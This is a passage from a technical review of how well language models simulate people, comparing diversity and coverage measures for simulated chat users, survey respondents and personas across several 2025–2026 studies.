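The difference is clearer in the trip-planning conversations, where each user had a private list of about ten preferences. When greeted, the human user and the base model returned the greeting, while the instruction-tuned model replied that it was in town for the day and wanted places with outdoor seating that were safe during the Covid pandemic. A language model marked the preferences in each message and found an average of 2.8 to 6.6 for instruction-tuned users, 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people. The gap is partly an artefact, because instruction-tuned models copied the wording of the list, which made their preferences easier to spot. Even so, a chatbot tested on these models would get far more information in the first message than real customers give.

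### Letting one model choose from another's candidates

Base models sometimes drift off topic or lose track of what the speaker wanted. The tandem method is meant to fix this while keeping their variety. A base model writes several candidate replies, and an instruction-tuned model must pick one without editing it. In one version, the selector first plans what the user believes and wants, then scores the candidates. In the other, it takes the first candidate that meets every criterion on a list.

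The table compares the base Mistral-24B on its own with the same model when Qwen3-14B selects from its candidates.

| Base alone → tandem | Self-BLEU | Vendi score | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.02 → 0.02 | 6.2 → 5.4 | 0.97 → 0.93 |
| WildChat | 0.09 → 0.13 | 6.0 → 5.1 | 0.97 → 0.97 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.07 → 0.12 | 6.2 → 5.3 | 0.95 → 0.94 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.10 → 0.22 | 5.1 → 3.9 | 0.67 → 0.87 |
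| DialOp | 0.02 → 0.04 | 6.4 → 5.8 | 0.59 → 0.57 |

Self-BERTScore rose on every dataset except DialOp. The study gives no perplexity for the tandem method because the selector changes the probability of each reply in a way that neither model's own probabilities reflect. The clearest gain was in dialogue acts, where the distance from people fell from 0.181 to 0.088 for single turns and from 0.330 to 0.280 for three turns.

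Kang and colleagues describe the tandem's variety as close to the base model's, which is fair for Reddit but not for MultiWOZ, where its Vendi score of 3.9 is no better than the instruction-tuned Mistral-24B's when writing alone. The rise in MAUVE on MultiWOZ is also unreliable, since the same selector lowered MAUVE from 0.71 to 0.40 when the base Qwen3-14B was the writer.

A selector that favours one kind of reply inevitably reduces variety. If that kind makes up 20% of the base model's output and the selector chooses from ten candidates, at least one will be of that kind 89% of the time, so its share could rise from 20% to 89%. Taking the first acceptable candidate preserves more variety, because acceptable replies keep the same relative proportions as in the base model's output.

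In a control run for Reddit, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B chose among its own candidates, and the Vendi score was 3.1. The score was 5.6 when it chose among candidates from its base version, so the extra variety came from the base model's candidates rather than from the selection step.

Training on real users' messages is another way to improve a base model. Naous and colleagues trained Llama models on the human side of about 344,000 chatbot conversations. The results matched human messages better when training started from base models than from instruction-tuned ones. Their larger model scored 94.6 out of 100 for variety of wording in opening messages, compared with 94.0 for people and 74.4 for a prompted GPT-4o. GPT-4o's measured performance as an assistant also depended on the simulated user. It completed 74.6% of coding and mathematics tasks when GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4%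 when the trained model did.

### Where instruction-tuned models do better

Kang and colleagues write that "no single metric we report is, on its own, a definitive measure" of a good simulation. They rely on the agreement between perplexity, MAUVE, dialogue acts and the diversity scores. Some of that agreement is built in, because concentrating probability on a few replies lowers a model's perplexity on its own text, makes its continuations share more phrases and lowers its Vendi score. The instruction-tuned models received only brief prompts, so the study doesn't show how well they would do with detailed personas or instructions to vary their replies.

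Instruction-tuned models did far better than base models in a much larger comparison. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann et al., 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict the way groups of people had answered multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets. A perfect prediction scores 100, and giving every option the same share scores 0. The best instruction-tuned model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model scored 15.9. Qwen2.5-72B scored 27.6 with instruction tuning and 13.3 without.

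The advantage of instruction tuning depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by the entropy of the human answers, scaled so that 1 means an even split over all the options. On questions with near-consensus, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8 and became a loss on the most divided questions. They separated the effect into a gain of 6.46 points, which they attribute to better instruction-following, and a loss of 1.74 points because the answers became less spread out.

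However, the two kinds of model performed slightly different tasks. Hu and colleagues took the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters, but asked the instruction-tuned models to write out percentages, such as 30% for one option and 70% for another. They did this because written percentages were much more accurate for instruction-tuned models than the answer probabilities. An instruction-tuned model can therefore predict roughly how a public's answers divide and still give the same answer for nearly everyone when it simulates them one at a time.

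## Simulated survey respondents who answer alike

Many surveys ask people to pick a number from 1 to 5 instead of writing an answer, and text measures are nearly useless on such data. If everyone answers 3, many programs would report a self-BLEU-4 of 0, the best possible score, because the answers are so short. By word counts, 1 is as different from 2 as from 5. Perplexity can show how much probability a model gave its digit, but not whether different agents chose different digits.

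Joining each agent's answers into one string doesn't help. Xiao and colleagues had 1,144 agents answer the 44 questions of a personality test. Only 625 different runs of four answers are possible, and self-BLEU compares each agent's string with those of the other 1,143 agents, which contain about 46,900 runs in total. Even if the agents answered at random, nearly every run in one agent's string would also appear in another's, so their self-BLEU-4 would be close to 1, the score for exact copies.

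Xiao and colleagues instead treated each respondent's 44 answers as a point in a space with 44 dimensions. Two respondents who differ by one point on four questions are √4, or 2, apart. A simulated population forms a cloud of points, and a researcher can compare its shape with that of a cloud formed by human respondents. For the human cloud, they used 2,058 people in the United States who had taken the same test for Twin-2K-500, a public collection of survey answers.

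The researchers wrote the personas by combining values of 26 attributes, including age, country, occupation, religion, medical history and hobbies. They discarded 856 of the first 2,000 combinations as incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant, but kept those that were merely unusual.

### Coverage, evenness and local dimensionality

Imagine a bubble around each human respondent that reaches as far as that person's kth-nearest human neighbour. Coverage is the share of bubbles that contain at least one agent:

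coverage = (1/N) Σⱼ 1[dⱼ ≤ rⱼ]

Here N is the number of people, dⱼ is the distance from person j to the nearest agent, and rⱼ is the radius of person j's bubble. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Naeem, Oh and colleagues designed the measure for generated images in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020).

Suppose five residents rate the new road 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and k is 1, so every bubble has a radius of 1. A thousand agents who all answer 3 reach three of the five bubbles, for a coverage of 0.6. Two agents who answer 2 and 4 reach all five. Coverage doesn't depend on how many agents are in a bubble or how close they are to its centre. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) criticises such yes-or-no tests for generated images and proposes using the distance from each real item to the nearest generated one. In this example, that distance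 averages 1.2 for the thousand agents and 0.6 for the two.

The second measure, the Hopkins statistic, describes how evenly the agents fill the region they occupy. A program picks some agents at random and an equal number of random positions in that region, then finds the distance from each to the nearest other agent:

H = U / (U + W)

U is the total distance for the random positions and W is the total for the agents. If the agents are scattered at random, U and W are similar and H is about 0.5. If the agents form tight clusters, each has a close neighbour while most random positions are in empty space, so H approaches 1. If they are arranged in a regular grid, H falls towards 0. The human respondents score 0.57, which is a better target than 0.5 because real people cluster slightly.

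Local dimensionality estimates in how many independent ways neighbouring respondents differ. On a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within reach. On a plane it multiplies the number by four, and in d dimensions by 2^d. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances from one respondent to the k nearest others, the estimate is

LID = −1 / (average of ln(rᵢ/rₖ) for i = 1 to k − 1)

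These distances become more nearly equal as the number of dimensions increases. The nearer neighbours are typically 93% as far away as the kth at the human value of 14.4, and 82% at a value of 5.

### Eight models compared with people

| Personality test | Coverage | Hopkins statistic | Local dimensionality | Answer options in effect used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | 3.69 |
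| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 2.98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 3.23 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 3.36 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 3.02 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 3.58 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 1.36 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 4.49 |

The last column is the inverse Simpson index, averaged over the questions. CoSER-Llama-8B used only the answers 1, 3 and 5, and 83.7% of its answers were 3.

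Qwen3-4B looks reasonably close to people on coverage, but its dimensionality is only half the human value. Both results can hold because a thin curve can pass through many of the neighbourhoods around human points. In one of Xiao and colleagues' illustrations, points along a single line cover 89% of these neighbourhoods.

MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, has the opposite problem. Its agents are evenly spread and differ in more ways than people do, but almost none of them is near a real respondent. Agents that answered at random would produce much the same pattern. People's answers to related questions tend to be correlated, so random combinations of answers are usually far from any real person's. High dimensionality can therefore reflect noise, and coverage is needed to rule that out.

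The human coverage of 1 is not a realistic target, because it comes from comparing people with themselves. Naeem and colleagues give the score to expect when N people and M agents answer in exactly the same way:

expected coverage = 1 − [(N − 1) … (N − k)] / [(M + N − 1) … (M + N − k)]

With 2,058 people and 1,144 agents, this is 0.73 if k is 3 and 0.89 if k is 5. Qwen3-4B's 0.80 may therefore be near or even above the score of a perfect simulation, since agents can reach more bubbles if they are spread more widely than people. The very low scores remain low for either value of k.

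Xiao and colleagues recalculated all three measures on samples of 50 to 1,100 agents and found that adding personas did not close the gap. Extra agents can't lower coverage, because the human bubbles stay the same, but they raised it only slowly. Dimensionality also rose little, and the Hopkins statistic moved further from 0.5. Human samples of the same sizes quickly levelled off at much better values. A company that sells simulated surveys could use many times more personas and still miss the same kinds of people.

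Training models to play characters didn't help either. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on characters from literature, has a coverage of 0.16, compared with 0.47 for the original. Similar training lowered Qwen3-32B's coverage from 0.64 to 0.56. HER-32B also had reinforcement learning, which raised dimensionality, meaning that the agents differed in more ways, but took them further from people, with a coverage of 0.38.

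### The ranking changes with the task

The same agents also judged 131 moral dilemmas on a five-point scale. CoSER-Llama-8B, which had collapsed onto the answer 3 in the personality test, effectively used 4.27 of the five options, more than any other model. Its dimensionality was also the highest, at 45.3. Qwen3-4B, which had the best coverage in the personality test, gave the narrowest range of moral answers, effectively using 1.20 options. All its agents gave the same answer on 17 of the dilemmas.

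The dilemmas had no human reference, so it is unclear whether 4.27 options is realistic or too many. The persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. This weak connection suggests that some of the variety is noise, although the prompt may also have weakened the connection by telling each agent to judge as an "impartial, third-person observer". Someone with the persona's views might set some of them aside when trying to be impartial.

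### Agents that follow their personas too closely

Each persona specified a low, neutral or high level for each of five personality traits. Xiao and colleagues measured fidelity as the rank correlation between the assigned level and the agent's score on that trait. With three equally common levels, ties limit this correlation to about 0.94. Qwen3-32B reached 0.94, so the order of its agents' scores matched their assigned levels almost perfectly.

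It did so by pushing them to the ends of the scale. The gap between its high and low agents averaged 13.7 standard deviations, measured by Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the spread within them. Two averages on a five-point scale can differ by at most four points, so a d of 13.7 means that the standard deviation among agents with the same assigned level was at most about 0.3. All five models with a fidelity above 0.9 had gaps of more than 6 standard deviations.

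Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with personality differences between human groups, which are usually between 0.1 and 0.5. This comparison exaggerates the fault, because the high and low agents are designed to differ in the trait being tested. It would be fairer to compare them with people who score high and low on the same trait. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top and bottom thirds differ by about 4.1. The most faithful models still clearly exceed that, but Qwen3-4B, with a fidelity of 0.81, is close at 4.2.

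MiniMax-M2-Her had a fidelity of 0.41 and a gap of only 1.1, but it had the worst coverage of all, so low fidelity didn't make a population realistic.

The coarse trait levels may also explain some of the collapse. Each agent is assigned a high, neutral or low level on each of five traits, which gives 243 combinations, whereas real people's traits vary more finely. If agents answered every question from these levels alone, they would fall into at most 243 clusters, in a space with roughly five independent directions. Seven of the eight models have a dimensionality between 4.6 and 7.3, which a model could produce by following its instructions literally.

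### Varied introductions and similar answers

Every agent also introduced itself three times in free text, so the variety of the text can be compared with the variety of the answers. Xiao and colleagues embedded the first 512 characters of each introduction, averaged each agent's three embeddings, and then estimated the dimensionality.

| | Coverage, personality answers | Dimensionality, introductions | Distinct opening sentences | Texts with the commonest opening pattern | Variation due to persona |
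|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 17.5 | 57% | 13.6% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 20.8 | 77% | 7.5% | 0.34 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 19.5 | 94% | 1.4% | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 16.6 | 72% | 2.9% | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.44 | 20.2 | 75% | 4.3% | 0.41 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 25.5 | 93% | 1.3% | 0.22 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 21.4 | 74% | 20.5% | 0.28 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 26.5 | 96% | 2.1% | 0.17 |

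Models with more varied introductions tended to cover fewer of the human answers, with a rank correlation of −0.74 between the first two columns across the eight models. The model with the most varied introductions gave the survey answers least like people's. Eight models, several of them related, are too few to establish a general rule.

The last column helps to explain why. It gives the share of variation in seven style features, such as the rate of hedging and emotional words, that comes from differences between personas. The rest, 83% for MiniMax-M2-Her, comes from differences among the same persona's three texts. Averaging the three texts reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. If the embeddings vary in the same way as the style features, differences between personas would still make up only about 40% of the variation in MiniMax-M2-Her's averages, compared with about 75% for Qwen3-4B.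 The most varied introductions are therefore the least informative about the persona. For example, one of MiniMax-M2-Her's agents counts seedlings and mentions a wife's complaint instead of describing itself.

Qwen3-4B's repeated openings may also overstate how similar its agents are to one another. The researchers took the first 500 texts from each model. If the file lists each agent's three texts together, those 500 come from only about 167 agents, and an agent that introduces itself the same way every time lowers the share of distinct openings even if no other agent uses that opening. Such repetition within an agent is partly desirable.

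Introductions can also share a structure even when their opening sentences differ. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B have similar shares of distinct openings, but Llama's introductions follow the same eleven steps in the same order, from a greeting through work, hardship and hobbies to a closing summary. Its 62-year-old French electrician covers his health, then gardening, then politics, while Qwen3-30B's 63-year-old electrician in Chennai tells a life story that includes a husband's death and an old arrest. Measures of shared words would hardly detect Llama's template, because each agent fills the steps with different details, and an embedding of the first 512 characters leaves out most of the template.

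The models also tended to leave age and social class out of their introductions. On average, 89% of introductions stated the persona's gender and 86% its country, but 30% stated its age and 23% its social class. The researchers counted these mentions by keyword, so an introduction that only implied the persona's class through its job didn't count. The gender figure is probably too high because the program seems to match parts of words, which would make "man" match "many" and "human".

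### Personas that do not match the reference

The most obvious objection to the comparison is that the personas were random combinations of attributes, not a sample of the public. They came from several countries, including India, Brazil and Nigeria, while all the human respondents lived in the United States. Xiao and colleagues reply that this makes their estimate conservative, because a population drawn from the whole world would be harder to cover than one from a single country.

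The reply is only partly convincing. A simulated Nigerian farmer might rightly answer unlike any American and so cover no American's neighbourhood. The mismatch could therefore lower coverage even if the simulated answers haven't collapsed. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) provides some evidence that matching matters. For demographic groups in a US survey, simulated answers fitted worse where the personas were less like the group's real members. The ordinary correlation was 0.631 but the rank correlation was only 0.323, so a few badly matched groups may account for much of the relationship.

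A better test is to give the model the profiles of the same people whose answers form the reference. Xiao and colleagues did this with Qwen3-32B and all 2,058 respondents, then plotted the answers in two dimensions using t-SNE. The people's answers spread fairly evenly, while the agents' answers split into separate clusters. Mismatched personas are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. However, t-SNE can exaggerate clusters, and the plot doesn't measure how much variety was lost.

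In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions from Twin-2K-500, then asked both the person and the simulated twin new questions. Across 19 studies, the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's for 154 of 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.252 from those of the people they imitated, but by only 0.175 from the answers the model gave without a persona.

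A simulated population's answers can also vary by the right amount but be matched to the wrong people. The correlation between a twin's answer and the corresponding person's averaged only 0.20. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared personas with human survey respondents by demographic group. Where one human group favoured a position more than another group did, the personas differed in the same direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and in the opposite direction in 51. None of the three cloud measures could detect these mismatches, because their values would stay the same if the agents exchanged answers.

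The number of attributes could be another cause of the collapse. Xiao and colleagues always used 26, so their results don't show whether simpler personas would have done better. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* found that adding attributes brought personas closer together inside a model. It also tested predictions of consumer behaviour. Personas with only an age and a gender were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 52.7% for automatically generated customer profiles with far more detail.

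Another technical weakness of the dimensionality estimate is that its formula assumes distances can take any value, but answers on a five-point scale are whole numbers. Macocco, Glielmo and colleagues (2022), in *Intrinsic dimension estimation for discrete metrics*, warn that methods made for continuous data can give biased results on questionnaires. Using the same formula for people and agents only partly solves this problem, because agents who use fewer options have more ties. If two agents give identical answers to all 44 questions, the distance between them is 0, and its logarithm is undefined.

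Most of the tested models have between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and none is a leading commercial system. Xiao and colleagues also left out base models because they don't reliably follow a persona prompt, so the comparison can't show how much of the collapse predates instruction tuning.

### Evolving a program that writes personas

Paglieri and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by improving the program that writes the personas. The program first sketches all the people one after another, placing each at a different position on two or three scales that matter for the topic. For a survey about AI replacing office workers, the scales measure how threatening and how promising the person finds the technology. The program then expands each sketch into a full persona.

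Paglieri and colleagues searched for a better program using AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite code and keeps the versions that score best. Each version wrote 25 personas for every training questionnaire, and the agents answered on five-point scales. The researchers averaged each agent's answers on each scale and scored the spread of the resulting points with six measures, including the average distance between points and the size of the largest empty region. They used several measures because a single one is easy to exploit. For example, a few extreme agents can enclose a large volume with nobody in the middle.

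These measures reward answers spread over the whole questionnaire, whether or not any real person would give them. The researchers therefore tested the winning program against 1,000 people's answers to a personality test, which the search had not used.

| 100 agents per method | Share of human range covered | Agents within human range | Divergence from human proportions (lower = closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
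| Evolved program | 62.9% | 98% | 0.99 |
| Program rewritten once by Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.1% | 100% | 2.16 |
| Personas based on US statistics | 51.5% | 100% | 3.00 |
| Personas with invented childhood memories | 44.0% | 100% | 3.73 |
| Name only | 28.1% | 100% | 5.03 |

The method in the second row is the hardest to beat because it had the same starting program and goal as the evolved program. In repeated samples of 80 agents, the evolved program's advantage over it averaged 7.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.0. A separate group of real people covered 91.1% of the human range, so the evolved program reached about two thirds of the achievable coverage. These percentages aren't comparable with Xiao and colleagues' coverage scores, which come from 44 separate answers and a much larger population.

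Three language models checked 1,000 personas for absurdity and rated 93.0%, 97.7% and 99.2% of them as realistic, respectively. The rejected personas were only mildly odd, such as a medical student with the financial skills of a hedge-fund manager. The models read the personas' descriptions, not their answers, and no people repeated the check. Answering within the human range is also weak evidence of realism, because agents given only a name scored 100% on that measure by staying near the average.

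The personality test was less independent of the training than it seems. The search never used the human answers, but the model that wrote the training questionnaires had this test as one of its four examples. Some personas also contain their own scores. One persona, a former union electrician, describes his sense of threat from AI as "sky-high at 0.91", so an extreme answer from him on that scale mainly reflects the number in his description.

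Evidence from open conversation partly addresses this concern. After a simulated car crash, agents from the other methods were almost always polite and cooperative. In one conversation from the evolved program, the drivers checked on each other and agreed to exchange insurance details, while in another they argued until one demanded the police. The evolved program's agents also produced more varied text by embedding measures, though Paglieri and colleagues warn that such measures cannot easily distinguish differences in meaning from differences in style or incoherence.

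### Asking for the whole distribution

A researcher who needs only the overall result could skip the individual agents and ask the model what percentage of the public would choose each option. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) compared the two methods using profiles of 2,414 real respondents to the World Values Survey in Turkey. In each of 20 runs, 40 agents with these profiles chose separately between several options, and the same model estimated the distribution directly.

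The most popular option received 69% of the agents' choices on average, compared with 36% in the direct estimates. The agents' entropy of 0.77 is equivalent to 2.2 equally popular options, and the direct estimates' entropy of 1.46 is equivalent to 4.3. Özkan counted a run as collapsed if the agents' top option had a share at least about 15 percentage points higher than the top option in the direct estimate, and 85% of the runs did. The agents concentrated most when one choice seemed objectively right.

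Özkan acknowledges that the 85% measures disagreement between two outputs of one model, not a difference from people. The direct estimates might be too evenly spread. On survey questions with known human answers, three models' direct estimates had standard deviations 26% to 37% larger than the human ones, while separate agents had only about half the human spread. Some of the collapsed runs could therefore partly reflect overly varied estimates, in addition to agents that are too alike.

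In a past national election, the largest party won 42.6% of the vote, but 88.0% of the agents chose it. The model's direct estimate was very close to the official result, but Özkan attributes the match to memory rather than successful simulation, since the model had probably seen that result in training.

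## Combining the measures when comparing populations

A researcher comparing two simulated populations on several scores needs to know which scores would reveal a fault. Zhou and colleagues tested this by deliberately damaging simulated users and checking whether the scores fell. Their simulated users work with AI assistants on projects such as web apps, games and design files.

They started from recorded sessions with real people and extracted a profile of each person, including the person's goal, requirements, manner and reasons for stopping. A language model then played that person in a new session with an assistant, starting from the same opening message. Each session ran once normally, as a control, and once with one of ten faults:

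- The simulated user favours one assistant, or stays dissatisfied whatever the assistant does.
- It approves broken work, stops too early, or states every requirement at the start instead of bringing them up along the way.
- It pursues a different goal, drops its requirements, changes its writing style, switches language, or debugs the assistant's code for it.

To compare whole populations, Zhou and colleagues used four families of measures, each with a maximum of 100 for a perfect match with real users:

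- The action mix is the overlap between the shares of simulated and real messages that report a bug, refine a request and so on. For each kind of message, a program takes the smaller of the two shares, then adds them up.
- Conversation statistics are message length, number of messages, lexical diversity, and the shares of messages with questions and with code. Lexical diversity is the share of distinct words in a sliding window of 50 tokens. A value 1.25 times the human one scores 80, as does a value 0.8 times the human one, so extra variety costs as much as missing variety.
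- Reaction to errors is how much more often users respond negatively after an assistant's error than at other times.
- Source of information is the proportion of requirements, decisions and diagnoses that come from the user and not the assistant.

The researchers drew 200 samples of 100 sessions and recorded the fraction in which the control population scored higher than the faulty one. A measure that couldn't distinguish the two populations would get 0.5. The table covers the eight faults that don't target the comparison between assistants.

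| Fault | Action mix | Conversation statistics | Reaction to errors | Source of information | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves broken work | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| States everything at the start | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Stops early | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Debugs for the assistant | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Changes writing style | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
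| Switches language | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Pursues another goal | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Drops requirements | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Zhou and colleagues counted a fault as detected only if the control scored higher in at least 97.5% of the draws. By that standard, the four families detected two of the eight faults, which were approving broken work and stating everything at the start. The conversation statistics, the only family that includes lexical diversity, detected none. Lexical diversity is one of five statistics in that family, so it makes up a twentieth of the four-family average, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how it would have done alone.

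The other faults mostly concern individuals. To detect them, the researchers had language models compare each simulated session with the real one it came from.

Two raters who judged one pair of sessions at a time picked out the faulty session only 56% of the time, with half credit for "unsure". When the fault was that users stated everything at the start, the raters scored 50%, although the action mix detected that fault in every draw of 100 sessions.

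### From 10 to 100 sessions

| How often the control scored higher | 10 sessions | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves broken work: action mix | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Approves broken work: average of four families | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Approves broken work: best VISTA measure | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| States everything at the start: action mix | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
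| States everything at the start: average of four families | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Larger populations make the action mix more reliable because chance differences between sessions average out. They don't make the average of the four families better at detecting users who approve broken work, because that fault raises some scores and lowers others, and these changes partly cancel however many sessions are included. The fault lowers the action mix by 10.6 points and the source-of-information score by 4.2, but raises the other two scores by 6.7 and 2.1, so the average falls by only 1.5 points.

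VISTA, an earlier toolkit, checks whether simulated users stay consistent with their profiles. It gives higher scores to users who approve broken work, perhaps because someone who accepts everything has few chances to contradict a profile. It ranks this faulty population higher about four times in five with 10 sessions, and almost always with 100.

### A cutoff taken from real users

A population can beat a control and still be unrealistic, so Zhou and colleagues also set an absolute standard. They scored groups of real users against other real users and used the 2.5th percentile of those scores as the cutoff. When scores were averaged across the four families, every population whose users approved broken work or stated everything at the start fell below the cutoff, as did 53% of those whose users stopped early.

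Failing the real-user cutoff can show that something is wrong with a population, but not that the planted fault is responsible. In about 38% of the draws, the control scored below the population that approved broken work. If the researchers used the same populations for both tests, those controls must have failed the cutoff as well.

Stopping early even improved the scores, because the control users sent more messages than real people did. Cutting their sessions short brought both the number of messages and the action mix closer to the human values. Only a measure from SWE-Together, another set of tests, detected the fault in every draw. It measures how much of what real users asked for reappears in the simulation.

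A similar effect may explain a weakness of the action mix. It separated populations perfectly when every user approved broken work, but when only half the users did, none of the four families did better than guessing. If the controls were harder to please than real people, adding some users who approve everything would bring the overall mix closer to the human one.

### Wording, behaviour and content can disagree

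In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared self-BLEU with a measure of behaviour. They had one model read a real conversation and describe the user's task and habits, and a second model play the user from that description. They then trained the first model in several ways to write better descriptions.

One study compared 700 simulated conversations with real ones by having a language model describe each user's behaviour, grouping embeddings of the descriptions into 500 clusters, and calculating the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the simulated and real users' distributions across those clusters.

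| Training of the model that writes descriptions | Self-BLEU | Divergence from real behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.227 | 0.315 |
| Reinforcement learning on a fidelity score | 0.217 | 0.338 |
| Improved descriptions, written once | 0.196 | 0.270 |
| Token-by-token feedback during training | 0.202 | 0.308 |
| Improved descriptions, rewritten during training | 0.192 | 0.273 |

Reinforcement learning made the wording slightly more varied, with a self-BLEU of 0.192 against 0.227 for no training, but moved behaviour further from real users. Judged by self-BLEU alone, it would have looked better than no training. The table doesn't include self-BLEU for the real conversations, so it is also unclear which of the two scores is closer to theirs.

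The differences are small and are given without margins of error. Chance alone also produces some divergence. If 700 real and 700 simulated texts came from the same source and were equally likely to fall into any of 500 clusters, the divergence would be about 0.22 with natural logarithms. Using several descriptions per conversation would reduce this chance divergence.

*SimInter* (Shahabi, Roshandel and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer conflict between measures. It simulated people asking for film recommendations, using two kinds of profile. The basic profiles contained statistics about each person's past choices, and the enriched ones added traits from a simulated interview, such as how the person makes decisions. Each of the 100 simulated users had four conversations using the basic profile and four using the enriched one.

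| Average per user | Basic profile | Enriched profile |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of film aspects discussed | 0.859 | 1.619 |
| Entropy of films mentioned | 2.409 | 2.034 |
| Share of words that are distinct | 0.728 | 0.674 |
| Embedding distance between messages | 0.500 | 0.532 |

The aspect entropies are equivalent to about 5.0 equally common aspects, such as pacing or acting, for the enriched users and 2.4 for the others. The film entropies are equivalent to about 8 equally common films for the enriched users and 11 for the others. The enriched users therefore discussed a wider range of aspects but a narrower range of films. They also used a narrower vocabulary, and one of them used "relentless" in three of its four conversations. The small rise in embedding distance could be due to chance.

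Averaging the four ratios of new to old scores would give a gain of 18%. A developer who needed users to bring up many different films would choose the wrong profiles by relying on that average. Shahabi and colleagues argue that "the goal is not to maximize every diversity metric" but to improve diversity on the dimensions that matter for the test.

All four scores describe variety within a single user. They would stay the same if every user discussed the same five aspects, so they don't show that the population became more varied. The gain in aspect entropy also depends on a filter for vague terms such as "film" and "story". Without the filter, aspect entropy rose by 0.366 instead of 0.760.

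### How much agents say, and how much it varies

An agent that says little gives a researcher few details to compare. Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in two measures when they simulated psychotherapy patients in *SimAI*. Each model played each of 45 short patient profiles four times.

Simulation Diversity is the average embedding distance from each answer to the most similar answer in another run, multiplied by the share of answers long enough to be informative. This keeps a model from scoring well on a few unusual answers. But a model with an average distance of 0.50 and 60% informative answers scores 0.30, and so does one with an average distance of 0.30 and 100% informative answers. Readers need to see the two factors separately to tell that the first model is evasive and the second is repetitive.

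For Behavior Diversity, Li and colleagues extracted up to 141 attributes from each conversation, such as symptoms and past treatment, and compared their values between runs. They separately report attribute coverage, the share of attributes with at least one value. This makes the result easier to interpret, but missing values still affect the diversity score. For example, if a patient mentions insomnia in two of four runs and doesn't mention sleep in the other two, the formula ignores the pair in which neither run has a value, gives the two matching runs a distance of 0, and gives each of the four mixed pairs the maximum distance of 1. The average distance is 0.80, although no two runs contradict each other.

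The measure also leaves little room to distinguish models, because a plain model that received only the patient's profile scored 0.94, compared with 0.97 for the full SimAI system.

Li and colleagues checked that both measures respond to known differences. Scores generally fell as they fixed more details of a patient in advance. Groups of ten conversations from different patients also scored higher than groups from one patient. Simulation Diversity separated the two kinds of group perfectly, and Behavior Diversity ranked a random pair of groups correctly 79% of the time. Few measures in this field have passed such a test on simulated people.

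Higher diversity came with some loss of consistency. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and rated SimAI highest for authenticity, at 4.60 out of 5. They rated it lower than the best competitor for staying in role, at 3.87 compared with 4.47.

### Precision and recall without a human reference

Precision and recall measure two other errors separately. Precision is lower when a model writes things that people don't, and recall is lower when it leaves out things that people do write. Le Bronnec and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models had higher precision and lower recall than base models.

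They also used the two measures to compare models with each other on 50 creative-writing prompts. With Llama-2 70B Chat as the reference, Mistral 7B Instruct had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.83. Nearly everything Mistral wrote was close to something from Llama, but 17% of Llama's texts were not close to anything from Mistral. The same comparison could show that one simulated population is a narrower version of another, but it would not show which is more like the public.

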